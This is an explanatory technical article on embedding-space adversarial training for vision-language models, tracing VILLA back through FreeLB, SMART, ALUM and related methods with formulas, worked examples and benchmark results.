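# Embedding-Space Adversarial Training of Vision-Language Models

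## What are embedding perturbations, and what does robustness mean here?

Embedding-space adversarial training trains a neural network on examples that have been made slightly harder. A search procedure adds a small vector, called a perturbation, to the network's embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each word and each region of an image. The perturbation is chosen to raise the network's error, and the network learns to give the right answer despite it. The original image and text are unchanged. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to models that process images and text together, in a version called VILLA.

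Training on worst cases began as a defence against changes to an image that no person would notice but that can make an accurate classifier fail. A network trained on such changes learns to resist them. Gan and colleagues instead wanted to use the technique to raise accuracy on ordinary test data.

### One image and one question

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defines visual question answering (VQA) as a task in which a system receives an image and a question about it in plain language and has to return an accurate answer. For example, the image could be a photograph of a man carrying a surfboard along a beach, with the question "What colour is the surfboard?" The system in this example is UNITER, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built at Microsoft and Gan and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

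UNITER's main network receives the photograph as a set of vectors rather than pixels. An object detector called Faster R-CNN first draws boxes around the things it recognises, such as the man, the board and perhaps a wave. For each box, it outputs a region feature, a vector of 2,048 numbers made by averaging its internal image features over that box. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. They trained the detector on Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, to predict attributes as well as object classes, which pushes information about colour into the vector for the board. They then discarded the predicted labels and passed on only the vectors.

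UNITER also represents the position of the box as seven numbers (four coordinates, width, height and area). Two learned layers convert the feature and the position to vectors of the same length, 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model, and UNITER sums these vectors.

The detector stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the rest of the system is trained. Tan and Bansal (2019) say this explicitly in *LXMERT*, a rival model from the same year, and keep exactly 36 boxes per image. Later training therefore cannot change how the detector responds to a changed pixel.

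A tokeniser splits the question into words and word fragments, and a table supplies one vector for each. UNITER adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. Unlike the detector, the table is learnable, so word embeddings change during training.

Both sets of vectors then enter a transformer as one sequence. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others. After a few layers, the vector for "surfboard" depends on the box that holds the board, and vice versa. UNITER has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large version. An extra token at the start of the sequence, with no meaning of its own, comes to summarize the image and text together, and a small classifier uses its vector to predict the answer. For VQA, the classifier chooses from the 3,129 most frequent answers.

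LXMERT instead processes the words alone in nine layers and the objects alone in five, then uses five more layers to let each side attend to the other. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2022) uses this difference to classify models as single-stream or dual-stream. It also covers later end-to-end models, which avoid frozen components by working from image patches or grid features.

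### Pretraining and fine-tuning

UNITER learns in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses millions of images with captions and no questions. In masked language modelling, the training program hides 15% of the words, and the model has to recover them from the remaining words and the image. Given "a man carries a ... along the beach", the model can recover the missing word from the image region that shows the board. In masked region modelling, the program replaces some region features with zeros, and the model has to use the caption and the rest of the image to reconstruct those features or predict how the detector classified those regions. In image-text matching, the program sometimes swaps in a caption or image from another pair, and the model has to decide whether the caption and image belong together.

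Chen and colleagues mask only one modality at a time, because the model couldn't reliably recover the board or the word for it if both were masked. They also added a fourth task, word-region alignment, which looks for the matching of words to regions with the smallest total distance between their embeddings and trains the model to reduce that distance.

The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights, adds a small new output network on top, and continues training on labelled examples of a single task. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. On the standard VQA test, the base model scored 67.03% without pretraining and 72.70% with all four pretraining tasks and all the pretraining data. This 5.67-point gain is a useful comparison for later gains on the same test.

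A large model with few labelled examples can also overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of the training set that do not carry over to new data. Regularisation is any change to training that reduces overfitting and so improves results on unseen data. Gan and colleagues give overfitting during fine-tuning as their reason for trying adversarial training.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

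$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The perturbation δ can be anything in the allowed set S, usually all changes below some size. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

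If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no perturbation in S can fool the model on that data, though perturbations outside S still might. Mądry and colleagues defined S as a set of small changes to pixels and tested their networks by attacking the pixels. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An accuracy of 46% is far from safe, but it measures resistance to changes that an attacker could actually make.

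For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. In the form that Gan and colleagues use, one step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, α the step size, ε the radius, and Π the return to the radius.

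Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, the step size is 0.1, the radius is 0.15, and the search starts from a perturbation of (0, 0). The first gradient is (3, 4), so the loss rises along both coordinates, somewhat faster along the second. Dividing the gradient by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.1 leads to (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient there is (0, 1), another step leads to (0.06, 0.18). That vector's length is about 0.19, which exceeds the radius, so the projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.15/0.19, or about 0.79. This gives about (0.047, 0.142), which has the same direction and a length of 0.15.

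Mądry and colleagues' own version instead uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate and limits each coordinate of the perturbation separately. With a limit of 0.15 per coordinate, the same two gradients would give (0.1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 0.2), which the limit cuts to (0.1, 0.15). Radii from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. LXMERT uses 36 image boxes with 2,048 numbers each, so a perturbation of the image side alone has 73,728 coordinates. Once the search ends, the training program computes the loss at the perturbed point and changes the model's parameters to lower it, so the next search uses a slightly different model.

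### Where a perturbation can enter

An outsider who wants a wrong answer about the surfboard controls only the photograph and the wording of the question. Changing the pixels or words is an input-space attack. Altered pixels have to pass through the detector, which may then move a box, lose one, or change its description of every box. Words are also difficult to alter because they are discrete. An attacker can replace "colour" with "shade", but no word lies a tenth of the way between them, and a careless substitution changes the meaning of the question, so the old answer no longer holds.

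The embeddings lie one step further into the model. They are continuous, so PGD can add (0.047, 0.142) to the vector for "surfboard" even though the new point usually doesn't match any word. An embedding-space perturbation need not correspond to any real sentence or photograph. Gan and colleagues accept this openly because they care about the model's final accuracy, not about producing adversarial images. Whether a given radius around an embedding covers the effect of a pixel attack depends on the detector as much as on the radius.

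A perturbation can also be added even deeper in the model, to the vectors that pass from one transformer layer to the next. By then the representations of words and image regions have mixed, and the perturbation corresponds even less closely to anything someone outside the system could type or photograph.

### Clean accuracy and two kinds of robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test data. The standard test for VQA is VQA v2. Goyal, Khot and colleagues built it (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016) because models were answering from the question alone. In the earlier version of the dataset, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. They therefore collected pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. The new dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on roughly 200,000 images, with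 ten human answers to each question for scoring.

Visual commonsense reasoning (VCR) is harder. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) presents 290,000 multiple-choice problems about 110,000 movie scenes. The model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales for it, and the strictest score requires both to be right. Guessing scores 25% on each step and 6.25% on both, while people score 85% on both.

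Robustness to natural variation is accuracy on inputs that differ from the usual test data but that nobody has optimised against the model, such as reworded questions, edited images, or a different mix of answers. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the VQA-Rephrasings dataset to test rewording. Annotators saw 40,504 questions from VQA v2 with their correct answers and wrote three rewordings of each that should have the same answer. A second round of annotators removed the bad ones. Models of the time did much worse on the rewordings. MUTAN's accuracy, for example, fell from 59.08% on the original questions to 46.87% on the reworded ones.

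IV-VQA, from *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), tests robustness to changes in the image. A generative network erases objects that neither the question nor the answer mentions. For example, removing the man from the beach photograph should not change the answer to a question about the surfboard's colour. The score is the share of answers that change, called flips, so lower is better. Three annotators checked almost 5,000 of the edited examples and agreed unanimously in 91% of cases that the old answer still held, so a small part of the flips may come from bad edits.

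A flip also doesn't always lower accuracy, because some flips correct a wrong answer. The weakest of their three models changed 17.9% of its answers, and 6.9% of all its answers went from wrong to right. Of the other two, the one with lower clean accuracy (66.0% against 70.3%) flipped less often (6.5% against 7.9%). A model with higher clean accuracy can evidently be less stable under edits, at least in models of this generation.

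Adversarial robustness is accuracy, or safe behaviour, under input-space attacks designed against the model. For example, an attacker with access to the gradients might look for a faint pixel pattern that changes the model's answer from "blue" to "red". Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, while robustness to natural variation concerns the average case. VQA-Rephrasings samples questions that people happened to write, and a model could answer them all correctly while an attacker still finds a wording that it gets wrong.

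Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both adversarial attacks and natural variation. Mądry and colleagues mean resistance to attacks. Shah and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, apply the word to shifted answer distributions, meaningful changes to images and adversarial attacks. Agarwal and colleagues describe training on their edited images as similar to adversarial training, although they use a fixed rule to choose which object to erase and do not search for edits that fool the model. Li, Gan and Liu (2020) are the clearest about which sense they mean. In a footnote to *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, they say they do not study adversarial robustness because no adversarial benchmark was available. Their robustness results, including those on VQA-Rephrasings and IV-VQA, all concern natural variation.

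Embedding-space adversarial training could therefore raise the score on any of these four benchmarks in two ways. It may make the model harder to fool, including by attacks on its input pixels or words, or it may act as regularisation, reducing overfitting while leaving the model about as easy to attack as before.

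## Why did language researchers start perturbing word embeddings?

The researchers who first applied adversarial training to word embeddings wanted to regularise their models. They perturbed embeddings because words are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny shifts, which can be made to an embedding but not to the text itself.

Researchers can swap whole words, but the label must still be correct after the swap. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) saw no reliable way to ensure this without human checkers, even with a strong language model as a guide. Some researchers train on altered sentences anyway. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) calls this "vanilla" adversarial training to distinguish it from training on perturbed embeddings.

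### Regularisation, not defence

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the problem by perturbing the embeddings. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s, computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label, and took a single step of length ε in the direction that lowers it:

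$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Training then minimised the ordinary loss plus the loss at s + r.

Because the embeddings are learned, training can make them so long that a perturbation of fixed length ε becomes negligible, leaving the classifier no more stable than before. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalised the embeddings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed with each word weighted by its frequency.

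They also tested virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels and can therefore also use unlabelled text. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right, and trains the network to reduce the change. The change is measured with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

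Miyato and colleagues proposed perturbing word embeddings only as a way to regularise a classifier. They wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

Adversarial training worked well as regularisation. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training examples, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and the virtual variant cut it to 5.91%. Adversarial training also moved "bad" from third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the embedding space to 19th. The two words had been close because they fit the same grammatical slots.

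Miyato and colleagues also tried similar random noise, because many people assumed that adversarial training was just training on noisy data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it barely raises the loss. The error rate was 7.20% with noise on labelled reviews and 6.78% with noise on both labelled and unlabelled reviews. Adversarial training was clearly better, but noise with unlabelled data still achieved about two-fifths of the improvement from virtual adversarial training.

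Virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes, with an error of 19.1% against 17.9%. The dataset consists of short review snippets, with fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples and millions of unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on the labelled text, making the network's predictions more stable but less accurate.

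### How FreeLB works

By 2019 the standard language models were large pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, and running several passes through the network for every update had come to take a lot of compute. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", makes better use of those passes. Gan and colleagues later applied it to UNITER.

For each batch of sentences, FreeLB starts from a small random perturbation δ₀ of the word embeddings. It then repeats the following K times:

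1. Run the network forward on the perturbed embeddings and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to get two gradients, one for the perturbation and one for the model's parameters.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation one step up its own gradient and, if it has left the allowed radius, project it back.

Only then do the parameters change, in a single update with the accumulated gradient:

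$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)$$

Here X stands for the sentence's embeddings, y for its label and τ for the learning rate. Ordinary PGD training runs much the same forward and backward passes but trains only on the final perturbation, while FreeLB also trains on the earlier, milder ones. With a batch of 32 sentences and K = 3, the update averages over 96 perturbed examples, as if the batch were three times as large. These examples are all variations of the same 32 sentences, so the "virtual" batch adds no new text.

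The backward pass that computes the perturbation's gradient also yields the parameter gradients with almost no extra computation. But FreeLB needs K forward and backward passes per update, whereas ordinary training needs one of each, so with K = 3 each update takes about three times as much computation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this overhead in their conclusion.

An earlier method, FreeAT, saves more computation by updating the parameters at every ascent step, but this means each perturbation was computed for parameters that have since changed. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until the ascent steps are finished.

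Dropout causes a related problem because it switches off a random part of the network at each pass, so successive ascent steps would attack slightly different networks. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same part switched off throughout each search. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large scored 67.57, FreeLB without this change scored 69.31, and FreeLB with it scored 71.12. About half the gain therefore came from this change.

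### What FreeLB gained

The main test was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa-large entry combined seven models for each task. BERT-base's gains were uneven. Its score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and has only about 2,500 training examples, but fell on MRPC, a small paraphrase task.

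On the development sets, FreeLB also had a higher median than plain PGD training on every task, but often only slightly. On RTE, the medians over five runs were 88.1 for FreeLB and 87.4 for PGD, and FreeLB's runs had a spread of 1.2. On MNLI, a much larger task of the same kind, ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.2, PGD 90.5 and FreeLB 90.6, so PGD had already achieved most of FreeLB's improvement.

Zhu and colleagues attributed the better accuracy to greater stability in embedding space. To measure stability, they ran a 2,000-step PGD search around each development example and recorded how far the loss could rise. FreeLB models had the smallest median rise on all three tasks examined, which Zhu and colleagues called consistent with the models' accuracy. The results fit this explanation on RTE but less well on the other two tasks. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model had a loss rise about 20 times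 that of the ordinary model, yet scored higher (70.84 against 69.91). On MRPC, the ordinary model was the least stable of the three and the most accurate. Evidently, this training can make a model more accurate without making it more stable around its inputs, or more stable without making it more accurate.

### A penalty on changed predictions

FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label at the perturbed point. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead trained it to give the same prediction there as at the clean point, much as virtual adversarial training does:

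$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. In the second, ℓₛ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. SMART uses one ascent step and a radius of 0.00001 for each coordinate. For a sentence of 30 tokens with 768 numbers each, the whole perturbation is at most about 0.0015 long, a hundredth of the radius that FreeLB uses on RTE. The penalty is meant to make the model's output smooth around each training example, because Jiang and colleagues believed that large models overfit small tasks when their output changes too sharply between examples.

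SMART also penalises the model at each update for moving away from its own recent predictions. This penalty keeps fine-tuning close to the pretrained model and does not involve perturbed inputs.

The table gives development-set results for RoBERTa-large, with the number of training examples for each task. ALUM, in the last row, uses the penalty during pretraining.

| Training method | MNLI (393,000) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
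|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| PGD on embeddings | 90.5 | 69.7 | 87.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| ALUM, then ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9 | 68.2 | 87.3 |

With BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy on RTE even more, from 63.5 to 71.2, but most of that gain did not require adversarial perturbations. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty, the model still scored 70.8. When they removed the restraint on updates instead, it scored 71.2, so either part alone was enough to stop most of the overfitting. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 84.8, close to the 84.5 of ordinary fine-tuning.

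### Perturbations during pretraining

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the same kind of penalty to pretraining, in a method called ALUM. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the perturbation suits masked language modelling, because the hidden word is often only one of several that would fit, and a penalty based on the "correct" word would push the model away from reasonable alternatives.

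They trained BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. The single ascent step made each adversarial training step take about 1.5 times as long, so they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to match the total time. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on MNLI was 84.5% for standard BERT, 85.0% for the longer-trained BERT and 85.8% for ALUM. More than a third of ALUM's apparent gain over standard BERT therefore came from longer training, and the rest probably came from the penalty.

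RoBERTa had already been trained on far more text, and another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining barely changed its MNLI accuracy, which ended at 90.3%. With ALUM, it reached 90.9%.

Liu and colleagues also claimed better robustness. ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs designed to be hard for language models. That is a large gain, but the examples in ANLI are fixed. Nobody searched for new sentences that would fool the ALUM model, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would withstand an attacker who did.

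### Why images behaved differently

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training on pixels. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the loss with a toy problem. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak correlations at once, while the strong feature hardly changes. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and its clean accuracy drops to 95%. They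 prove that in this problem any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

The same researchers found an exception when there were few training images, as there are often few examples in fine-tuning. Adversarial training then raised clean accuracy, most visibly on handwritten digits, but the gain became a loss as the training set grew. This fits the large gains on RTE, but fits less well with the results on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, and with ALUM, which helped during pretraining on all of English Wikipedia.

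Liu and colleagues propose two hypotheses but test neither. The first is that pretraining on unlabelled data may let a model be both accurate and robust, since the known conflicts between accuracy and robustness came mostly from supervised learning. The second is that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to real data than perturbed pixels do.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, attribute the benefits of adversarial training in language to the discreteness of text. An altered sentence can occur in real text, for instance through a typo, so training on it teaches the model something useful, whereas adversarial pixel noise does not occur in real photographs. They tested the idea by converting images into sequences of entries from a learned visual vocabulary and changing some of the entries. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard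 classifier, then rose from 76.13% to 76.52% on clean ImageNet images and from 12.19% to 30.66% under a one-step pixel attack. These results are good evidence for training on discrete changes, but they do not explain why FreeLB or SMART works, because the perturbations in those methods are continuous and do not correspond to typos.

The choice of radius probably also matters. Mądry and colleagues set theirs at 8 brightness levels out of 255, the size of the attack they wanted to resist. Miyato and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on held-out data, and Zhu and colleagues report the best combination of radius, step size and K for each task, so both groups would have rejected a radius that damaged clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that image classifiers lose more accuracy when trained against stronger attacks, so some of the difference between text and images may come from the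 milder perturbations used for text.

### Cheaper substitutes

Within a year of FreeLB, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) removed the search in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and keeps SMART's penalty on changed predictions. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the task. The best of ten R3F runs scored 71.2 on CoLA, against published scores of 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART, and the best of ten on MNLI equalled SMART's 91.1. FreeLB's scores are medians, so the comparison with FreeLB favors R3F. Still, random noise did much better here than one would expect from the 2016 results, perhaps because much of the benefit comes from the penalty on changed predictions.

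FreeLB is still in use. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes it as a baseline defence, with K = 3 and the original radii, although Miyato and colleagues had ruled out using their own version as a defence.

In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) compared FreeLB with a KL-divergence penalty, which takes less compute, in a contest on formal logic. The model had to judge whether an argument was valid, however implausible its content, and pick out the relevant premises. The KL penalty applied to differences between the model's predictions for a simple and a complex wording of the same argument. On the English task with irrelevant premises, the base-size model had a ranking score of 57.53 with either method. The FreeLB version also used a squared-error penalty on paired wordings, and without FreeLB that configuration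 scored 45.03.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracies move in steps of about 0.53 percentage points, which implies a test of roughly 190 arguments, and both methods got all but one right. The untreated model missed two, and its ranking score was 45.99 because that score falls steeply at the first signs of bias. Shaikh and colleagues did not run FreeLB on their larger model because of the computation it required. They used the KL penalty instead, which gave a perfect score of 100. Unlike in most language tasks, a rule-based program generated the arguments, so they could reword an argument without changing whether it was valid.

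## How is a vision-language model trained on perturbed embeddings?

VILLA extends FreeLB's training loop to a model that takes images as well as text. It perturbs the region features and the word embeddings separately, and penalises predictions that change under perturbation, much as SMART does. Gan and colleagues use the same algorithm for pretraining and fine-tuning, because both stages minimise a loss over images and texts and differ only in the target. The target may be a hidden word in pretraining and an answer such as "blue" in fine-tuning. The researchers expected pretraining to help every later task, since a model that can find a surfboard in an image to recover a missing word can use the same skill to answer a question about the surfboard.

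The perturbations exist only during training. The finished model has UNITER's architecture and takes ordinary photographs and questions.

### Where the perturbations go

On the image side, VILLA perturbs the region features that the object detector extracts, not the pixels. Gan and colleagues add the perturbation to the symbol for the image in their formulas, but they explain in the text that they add it to the extracted features.

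Gan and colleagues give several reasons for perturbing detector features instead of pixels. The best models of the time already took these features as input, and features allow finer changes than pixels do. They cared mainly about accuracy, and most earlier researchers had found that training on perturbed pixels lowered clean accuracy. Perturbing pixels would also have required passing gradients from the transformer back through the detector, which Gan and colleagues call "non-trivial" to do reliably.

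The detector is frozen, so training on the perturbations does not change how it produces region features. If faint noise in the beach photograph makes the detector miss the surfboard, VILLA's training cannot correct the error. At most, it can teach the transformer to handle a slightly wrong vector for a surfboard that the detector did find.

On the text side, Gan and colleagues perturb word embeddings because, like Zhu and colleagues in FreeLB, they saw no reliable way to change words while keeping the meaning. Miyato and colleagues had normalised their word embeddings to prevent them from growing so large that the perturbation became negligible. Zhu and colleagues dropped that requirement, and Gan and colleagues do not mention restoring it. Region features cannot grow during training because the frozen detector produces them.

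VILLA, like FreeLB, leaves the position embeddings unchanged, so the perturbed surfboard stays in the same box and the words of the question stay in the same order. A real change to the pixels could also move or resize the box, which VILLA's perturbations do not do.

VILLA perturbs one modality at a time. The model receives perturbed region features with the clean question, and then clean region features with the perturbed question. The only reason Gan and colleagues give is that images and text have "distinct characteristics". Perturbing one modality probably lets the model always rely on one clean input, much as it does when UNITER's pretraining masks only one modality. Gan and colleagues got similar results when they perturbed both at once.

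### The training objective

Let v stand for the region features, w for the word embeddings, y for the correct label and f for the model's predicted probabilities. VILLA's objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,w,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(v,w),\,y\big) + R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R_{\text{KL}}(\theta)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second is the loss on perturbed inputs, with one search for each modality:

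$$R_{\text{adv}} = \max_{\|\delta_v\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,\,w),\,y\big) + \max_{\|\delta_w\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(v,\,w+\delta_w),\,y\big)$$

The third compares the perturbed predictions with the clean one:

$$R_{\text{KL}} = \max_{\|\delta_v\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,\,w),\,f_\theta(v,w)\big) + \max_{\|\delta_w\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(v,\,w+\delta_w),\,f_\theta(v,w)\big)$$

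D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Gan and colleagues call this weight α, but they also use α for the unrelated step size of the search.

If the perturbations are tiny, both adversarial losses almost equal the clean loss and the KL term is almost zero, so the objective is close to three times the clean loss.

### What the KL term adds

Suppose the only candidate answers are "blue" and "red", and "blue" is correct. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on the clean input, and 0.6 and 0.4 when the region features are perturbed. The KL divergences in the two directions are

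$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.0216, \qquad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.0226$$

and their sum is about 0.044. With the weight of 1.5 that Gan and colleagues used for VQA, this adds about 0.066 to the total. The label loss on the perturbed input is much larger, at −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

The label loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the KL term depends on the probabilities of all the candidate answers. For example, with a third candidate, "green", a perturbation might change the probabilities of blue, red and green from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The label loss would stay at 0.36, because "blue" still has a probability of 0.7, but the KL term would be about 0.14. The KL term also penalises changes that help. In the two-answer case, a perturbation that raised "blue" from 0.7 to 0.8 would lower the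 label loss but add a KL penalty of about 0.054.

The KL term can't replace the label loss, though. If the model is confident that the board is red, with or without the perturbation, the KL term is zero.

Gan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used similar penalties mostly to learn from unlabelled data or to balance accuracy against robustness. Their own goal was better accuracy on new data, and they kept the penalty because it helped with that.

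The penalty needs a probability for each possible answer, which most of Gan and colleagues' tasks provide. In image-text retrieval, however, the model learns to score a matching image and caption above a mismatched pair, using a ranking loss instead of cross-entropy. Gan and colleagues list a KL weight of 1.0 for this task but don't explain which probabilities they compare.

### One update, step by step

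Gan and colleagues set K, the number of ascent steps, to 3 in all their experiments. For each batch of images and texts, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation for the region features and another for the word embeddings.
2. Run the model on the clean inputs and compute the ordinary loss.
3. Run it with only the region features perturbed, and compute the label loss and the KL divergence from the clean prediction.
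4. Do the same with only the word embeddings perturbed.
5. Compute the gradient of the combined loss for the model's parameters, and add one third of it to a running total.
6. Move each perturbation a distance α in the direction that most raises its own label loss plus KL divergence.
7. If a perturbation is now longer than the radius ε, shorten it to ε.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 twice more, then update the parameters once with the running total.

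Steps 6 and 7 are ordinary PGD, except that the gradient includes the KL divergence. For the image side it is

$$g_v = \nabla_{\delta_v}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,w),\,y\big) + D\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,w),\,f_\theta(v,w)\big)\Big]$$

The random start is useful because of the KL term. With no perturbation, the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction. The label loss does not have this problem.

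The algorithm picks each coordinate of the starting perturbation at random between −ε and ε, then divides it by the square root of the number of coordinates. This keeps the starting vector within the radius ε. For an image with 36 boxes, which has 73,728 coordinates, the vector is about 0.58ε long; without the division it would be about 157ε.

The radius and the step size α apply to all the regions of an image together. If a step spreads evenly over 36 boxes, each box's vector moves by a sixth of α. If only the surfboard affects the answer, nearly the whole step can go into the surfboard's vector. The words of the question also share one radius and step size.

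As in FreeLB, the parameters stay fixed during the search, and the model learns from several perturbations. It trains on the random starting perturbation and the results of the first two moves. The published algorithm then makes a third move, but it updates the parameters without running a pass on the result.

The algorithm also simplifies the objective, running only two searches in place of four separate maximisations (two for the label loss and two for the KL term). A single image perturbation has to raise both the label loss and the KL divergence, so it may not be the worst case for either. The published algorithm also omits the weight λ, although the settings for each task include it.

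Gan and colleagues don't say whether they kept dropout fixed throughout each search, as Zhu and colleagues did in FreeLB. If the clean and perturbed passes switched off different parts of the network, their predictions would differ even without a perturbation. The KL term would then penalise those differences too, and some of its benefit would not come from adversarial perturbations.

### Step sizes and the missing radius

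In the supplement to their paper, Gan and colleagues list the step size and KL weight for every task. Besides VQA and visual commonsense reasoning (VCR), they fine-tuned models on four other kinds of task:

- In NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images.
- In SNLI-VE, it decides whether an image supports a sentence.
- In the three RefCOCO datasets, it picks out the image region that a phrase describes.
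- In Flickr30k retrieval, it matches images with captions.

| Task | Step size, base model | Step size, large model | KL weight, base | KL weight, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| VCR | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| NLVR2 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SNLI-VE | 0.003 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| RefCOCO+ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| RefCOCO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
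| RefCOCOg | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flickr30k retrieval | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

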